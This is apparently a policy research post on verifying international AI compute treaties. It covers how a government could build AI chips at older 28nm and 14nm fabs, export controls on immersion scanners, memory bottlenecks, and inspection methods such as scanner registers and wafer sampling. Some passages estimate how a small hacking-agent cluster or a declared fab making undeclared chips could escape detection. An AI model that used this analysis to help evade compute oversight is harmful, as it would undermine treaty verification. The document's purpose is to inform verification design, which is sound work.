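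Military drones already use the TX2. The American company Skydio built its X2D around it, and the US Army chose that drone for short-range reconnaissance in 2022. Analysts who took apart Russian Lancet attack drones captured in Ukraine have reported finding the same module. Their finding is better evidence that Russia could get the module than that the Lancet is autonomous, since it doesn't show how much of the flying or targeting the module did. Tesla has used a 14nm processor of its own design for driver assistance in its cars since 2019. That use is civilian, but steering a car through traffic from camera images is a similar problem to steering a military vehicle.

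A processor of this size can also run a small language model. A phone with a memory bandwidth of 77 GB per second can generate at most 19 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. The TX2 has a bandwidth of about 60 GB per second, so its limit is 15. That could be enough to interpret spoken orders or summarise messages without a radio link, but the model would be much less capable than V4 Flash.

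### How capable are the models, and how many can run?

A downloaded model runs more slowly on older chips but is just as capable, so the danger depends first on how good the published models are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models on cyber tasks.

Later estimates of general ability give a similar or smaller gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. It puts the best open models about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, which can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. *Open source*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found a lag of two to five months. Neither estimate is specific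 to hacking, so they don't show that the cyber gap has closed.

With a lag of only a few months, a government would probably get a better model sooner by downloading and fine-tuning one than by training its own on old chips.

Older chips fall much further behind when a government wants to run very large numbers of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* measured 8,973 tokens per second from one H100 while each user received 50. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* reports 44,489 for the B200 on the same test. Dividing the H100's result by its advantage over the V100 in bandwidth, and separately by its advantage in arithmetic, gives a rough range for the V100's output.

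| Chip | Tokens/s per chip | Chips for 1,000 streams | Chips for 1 million streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (estimated) | 1,100–2,400 | 21–45 | 21,000–45,000 |
| H100 | 8,973 | 6 | 5,600 |
| B200 | 44,489 | 2 | 1,100 |

The V100 range is probably optimistic for agents. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens, while the coding sessions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* grow beyond 100,000. A model keeps a record of the session, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for each new token. For Llama 2 70B, the cache takes 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 43 GB at 128,000, which is more than a V100 can hold. Newer models compress the cache, in some cases by about a factor of ten, but long sessions would still reduce the number of agents each chip could run.

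Newer hardware is also improving faster at running AI agents than at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A country limited to older chips would therefore struggle to match a rival that used millions of agents for research or network defense.

A hacking unit might need far fewer. An agent that has to generate a million tokens to break into a network would take about six hours at 50 tokens per second, or 11 hours at 25. For many operations, that delay wouldn't matter. On the estimates above, a thousand such agents would need 21–45 V100s and draw 13–27 kilowatts, while a million would need 12–27 megawatts. Satellites might find the larger site but would almost certainly miss the smaller one.

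## Could a hidden fab make these chips with older tools?

A few dozen V100s for a hacking unit could come from existing stock, but a 100-day training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs 26,500. If inspectors already tracked existing chips under a treaty, a government that wanted that many would have to make them secretly. It might use a factory that inspectors don't know about, or a declared factory that normally makes something else. Either way, it would need only about 980 wafers, at the 27 good V100-sized dies per wafer assumed earlier.

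A small order of chips requires every type of machine that a large order does. For a treaty, the key factor is how many of those types are scarce enough for governments to control or inspectors to track, which depends on the manufacturing process.

### What each process needs

The hardest machines to replace are scanners, which print the patterns on the wafer. The finest line a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

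*K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

where numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. *K* has a theoretical minimum of 0.25, the value that US export rules use. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for fine patterns use 193nm light. With air under the lens, the aperture is at most about 0.93, so the finest line is 52nm wide. Immersion scanners put water there, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and narrows the line to 36nm. EUV scanners, with 13.5nm light and an aperture of 0.33, reach about 10nm.

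Lines need gaps of similar width between them, so wires printed in one immersion exposure can repeat every 72nm at best. To space them more tightly, the fab has to split a layer into several exposures. The spacings below are approximate figures for TSMC's processes.

| | 28nm | 16/14nm | 7nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the tightest wires | 90nm | 64nm | 40nm | about 28nm |
| Scanner for the finest layers | Immersion | Immersion | Immersion or EUV | EUV |
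| Immersion exposures for those layers | Usually 1 | 2 | 3–4 | – |
| Transistor | Planar | FinFET | FinFET | FinFET |

The figure of three to four exposures at 7nm comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. It also reports that the first 7nm chips were made with immersion scanners because EUV wasn't ready. Each extra exposure has to line up with the previous one, so multiple patterning needs more accurate scanners as well as more time on them.

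FinFETs add work for other machines. At 16nm the fins are only about 48nm apart, too close to print in a single exposure, so fabs usually print a coarser set of temporary lines, deposit a thin film on their sides and remove the lines, which leaves a pattern with twice as many lines. They then etch the fins into the silicon, grow crystal on the fin ends and wrap a metal gate around the middle in layers a few atoms thick. A planar 28nm production line makes no fins, so it can do without much of this equipment, but it still needs immersion scanners.

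### How far the controls reach

Export controls are looser for most of the equipment in a 28nm fab, but not for the scanners. US rules depend on both the machine and the fab that will use it. The control list in the US federal regulations puts immersion scanners under stricter controls if they can align a new pattern with the last one to within 1.50nm. This threshold separates ASML's NXT:1980i from its newer NXT:2000i. Many ordinary machines for etching, deposition and assembly fall into a general category controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters need a licence for very few countries. Other entries on the list cover specialised tools for advanced nodes.

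The 2022 US controls count a 14nm FinFET line as advanced but not a planar 28nm one, and they restrict the supply of even ordinary machines to advanced lines. A Chinese company that wasn't on a US blacklist could therefore buy many American etching and deposition tools for a 28nm line that it couldn't buy for a 14nm one. SMIC has been on a US blacklist since 2020.

The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's newer immersion scanners since 2023 and for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since 2024. Japan, home to the scanner maker Nikon and the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in 2023. Both countries still let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including models they can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers can't service equipment in China's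 advanced fabs. The US hasn't substantially updated its equipment controls since December 2024, according to the same article.

Congress may remove most of the remaining difference in how export controls treat 28nm and 14nm production. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of immersion scanners to all of China, whatever the buyer makes with them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would also restrict equipment, spare parts and servicing for five named companies, including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the US applied its own rules to their companies.

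The bill was not yet law in late November 2026. 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), citing the trade newspaper Digitimes, reports that Congress was still negotiating the text and planned to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch government opposes the proposed restrictions, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) also reports. About a fifth of ASML's revenue this year comes from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

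China would struggle to replace the scanners with its own. Tom's Hardware found no Chinese equivalent suitable for volume production, and no confirmation that any fab was using the immersion scanner from the Shanghai company SMEE in production. Chinese firms such as Naura and AMEC are much stronger in etching and deposition. So at 28nm, the scanner is the main foreign machine that a Chinese fab would find hard to do without.

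But export controls mostly affect new purchases, and China already has many of these machines. SMIC uses ASML and Nikon immersion scanners on its 7nm lines, and 7nm chips are harder to make than 14nm ones. The claim that 14nm is less controlled is legally wrong for China, but China still has its existing 14nm lines. Many of the strictest US export-control entries apply only to exports to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A treaty covering every party would need its own rules for those outside this group.

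### Memory needs another factory

The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A 32 GB V100 has four HBM stacks with eight memory dies in each, so 26,500 V100s need about 850,000 memory dies. Roughly 700 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so the memory would take about 1,200 wafers even if every die worked, which is more than the processors would take.

A logic fab can't easily switch to making memory, because DRAM needs tiny capacitors and a different sequence of steps. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM for frontier accelerators.

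Bonding ordinary DRAM directly to the processor, as the DF1000 does, avoids those three suppliers but still requires a DRAM factory. Wei Shaojun's 2025 design used 18nm DRAM, and the 2022 US controls also restrict supplies to Chinese fabs that make DRAM at 18nm or below. A chip with mature logic can therefore contain memory that counts as advanced under the controls.

A treaty could define such memory by bandwidth per unit area, as the US control list does. The list counts any DRAM package or stack as HBM if it delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre, whether or not it meets the industry's HBM standard. Each of the V100's stacks delivers 225 GB per second from about 92 mm², or about 2.4 GB per second per mm², so it only just qualifies. d-Matrix expects about 33 from its bonded memory, while a typical graphics memory chip delivers about 0.4. The measure could therefore cover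 bonded DRAM as well as HBM without covering the memory in ordinary computers. The US definition excludes packages whose main function is processing, so inspectors would need a separate test for finished accelerators.

Memory is a weaker bottleneck for inference than for training, because some inference chips, such as Groq's, hold all their memory on the die and don't need a separate memory factory. A training chip could use graphics memory, but its memory bandwidth would be much lower.

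The choice of memory also affects packaging. TSMC mounts processors and HBM side by side using a method called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company offers comparable scale or yield. Nvidia used CoWoS for the V100 too. A processor with graphics memory on the circuit board needs only conventional packaging, which many more companies can do. Inspectors who monitored CoWoS would see most accelerators designed for large-scale training, but could miss slower ones that use graphics memory.

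### What the proposals would watch

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is worded broadly enough to cover older fabs. It would require monitoring of any facility "producing or potentially producing AI chips", with the definitions left to an annex, and would halt AI chip production wherever monitoring wasn't possible. The drafters' notes are narrower. They emphasise EUV machines, HBM and 5nm plants, none of which a 14nm accelerator with ordinary memory would use. Such a chip would still go through other steps on the drafters' list, such as packaging and testing, but the notes don't cover how inspectors would choose among the much larger number of older plants.

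The draft is also ambiguous about equipment. Any transfer of machines for making AI chips, even between parties, would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council, but parties could freely trade machines for making other advanced chips. The same immersion scanner can print both AI accelerators and car processors, so the annex would have to specify which rule applies to it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a system in which inspectors would account for chipmaking machines, check factory designs and monitor everything entering or leaving, but only at "cutting-edge" fabs. It presents this system as a hypothetical, not a recommendation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, suggests inspecting semiconductor factories to determine how many chips they make and of what kind. That would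 work for any manufacturing process, old or new, if inspectors could get into enough factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. By their classification, two include export controls on fab equipment and three include fab inspections, but none includes both. Using both matters more for older fabs than for 5nm ones, because neither an older fab's equipment nor its products clearly show that it makes AI chips.

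Even researchers at MIRI disagree about how ready fab inspections are for use. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate them as highly feasible within a year. Barnett and colleagues, including Scher, give them only a medium grade, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. They give the same grade to controls on equipment and materials, but a high grade to watching for new fab construction. Barnett and colleagues have in mind the few dozen highly advanced fabs that make AI chips today, so their medium grades are probably too generous for 28nm production.

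### How difficult is a secret supply chain?

Scher and Thiergart conclude that building a chip supply chain covertly "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They don't specify a manufacturing process, but their judgement seems right even at 28nm for a country starting from nothing. That country would need immersion scanners from one of two companies, a DRAM plant or a supplier of fast memory, hundreds of other machines, experienced engineers, and a large building that uses a lot of power. Satellite images could reveal the construction, and many people would know about the project.

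The judgement is less convincing for a country like China, which already has a 14nm line and a DRAM industry, because it wouldn't need to build the whole supply chain in secret. Inspectors would know where the fabs were, but would have to find out whether a small share of their output was going into AI accelerators. Whistleblowers could still help, but satellite pictures of the buildings wouldn't show how the chips were being used.

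Koopmanschap and Barten say that covert fabs can't produce frontier AI chips today because the plants would have to be too large and complex. This claim is well supported, but a government doesn't need frontier chips to reach the lower proposed limits.

Their second claim is that covert fabs become feasible as treaty limits fall. They don't estimate the limit at which this happens, and it can't be worked out from the number of wafers alone. A fab that can process 10,000 wafers a month could supply the processors for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with about three days' worth of capacity, although each wafer would spend weeks in production. A lower limit makes the run easier to supply, but the fab needs the same kinds of machine to make 100 good wafers as to make 100,000.

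They also argue that hidden data centres will evade inspectors before hidden fabs do, because a fab would always be larger and easier to detect than the data centre its chips went into. This holds for a secretly built fab, since a chip factory is far more distinctive than the V100 cluster for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would draw only 1.6 megawatts, less than some ordinary commercial sites. It doesn't hold for a declared fab making undeclared chips, because detecting the building doesn't reveal which chips it makes.

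Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement begins. If a hidden fab could produce chips outside the system, inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.

### Which chips should count?

Closing the gap starts with the definition of an AI chip, and the US export thresholds would be a poor model for it. Those rules score a chip's total processing performance as

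*trillions of operations per second × bits per number*

and use the number format that gives the highest score. A chip designed for data centres needs a licence at 4,800, or at a lower score if it packs enough performance into each square millimetre.

| Chip | Calculation | Score | Score per mm² | Above a US threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 2.5 | No |
| DF1000 (claimed) | 520 × 16 | 8,320 | Not known | Yes |
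| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19 | Yes |

US export controls don't cover the V100. The US wants to keep its lead in advanced computing, so it can leave slow chips uncontrolled, but a treaty with a fixed limit on training would have to account for them.

The control list also lets fabs and trusted packaging companies clear a chip by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This is a sensible test for 5nm chips, but it would clear the V100, which has 21 billion. It would also clear a 28nm die of the largest size a scanner can print, which would have only about 11 billion, judging by the density of Nvidia's K20X. A treaty could catch such a die by lowering the threshold to 10 billion, but that would also catch the processor in the iPhone 12, which has nearly 12 billion. Inspectors could avoid this problem by checking both the process and the area of silicon in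 each package, since few phones or cars contain 800 mm² of logic.

### What else could inspectors track?

Immersion scanners are the best candidate for tracking among chipmaking machines. Two foreign companies supply them, sales records already exist, and 28nm and all the FinFET processes above 5nm in the first table depend on them. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips as limits fall. A register of each scanner's location would also address a concern behind the MATCH Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers fear that Chinese companies buy tools for older facilities and later move them to advanced ones.

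The register would include a lot of civilian industry. ASML has recently sold more than 100 immersion scanners a year, and chipmakers use them to make memory, camera chips and chips for network equipment as well as processors. The register would leave out most of the plants that make power components and simple microcontrollers, which use coarser patterns, so it would take much less work than inspecting every older fab. But it would have to be nearly complete, because a single unregistered scanner can expose more than 200 wafers an hour.

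Scanners need regular parts and maintenance, so the manufacturers' service records could help inspectors check which ones were running. A ban on servicing, as in the MATCH Act, would slow Chinese fabs down but could also cut off this information. According to 快科技, ASML argues that an export blockade would speed up China's development of its own tools. If that happened, foreign sales records would no longer account for every scanner.

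The other candidates cover fewer plants, but each would miss some accelerators.

| What inspectors track | What it would reveal | Civilian industry it would affect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 5nm-class production | A few leading fabs | Every mature-node chip |
| Immersion scanners | Most logic production from 28nm to 7nm | Many logic, memory and camera-chip fabs | Very old processes |
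| Very fast memory | HBM and bonded DRAM | A small number of memory makers | Chips with ordinary or on-die memory |
| Hybrid bonding machines | Stacked designs like the DF1000 | Makers of camera chips and flash memory | Chips without bonded layers |
| Packages with a lot of logic | Large accelerators, including ones made of chiplets | Makers of network chips and large processors | Small inference chips |

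Tracking very fast memory would affect the fewest companies and would probably cover any chip made on an older process for efficient large-scale training. Tracking bonding machines would add less, because phone cameras already use stacked silicon, so many legitimate plants would have these machines.

None of this shows what a declared fab is making. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent but concede that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the wafers.

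Random sampling gives an idea of the work involved. Suppose a fab processes 40,000 wafers a month, and in one year some of them carry V100-sized dies that it hasn't declared. If inspectors can choose wafers freely and always recognise an accelerator, the number they need for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

*ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share of wafers with accelerators)*

The table again assumes 27 good dies per wafer.

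| Size of 100-day run (FLOP) | Wafers with V100-sized dies | Share of the year's output | Wafers to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 98 | 0.02% | 14,700 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 980 | 0.2% | 1,460 |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 49,000 | 10% | 28 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 98,000 | 20% | 14 |

At the highest proposed limit, inspectors would need to examine little more than one wafer a month from each fab of this size that could make such chips. That rises to four a day at a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and about 40 a day at MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Sampling is therefore a practical way to check for large projects, but it becomes expensive when the projects are small.

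Checking photomasks would work better for the lower limits. Every chip design needs its own set of masks, however many wafers the fab makes with it, so the amount of checking depends on the number of designs in the plant, not the number of accelerators it makes. But the masks also reveal the commercial secrets of every company whose chips the fab produces. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, where a treaty requires checks on chip designs, a small group of experts from each country could do them under strict security. Governments might accept that for the few leading-edge plants, but much less readily for older fabs that make chips for hundreds of civilian customers.
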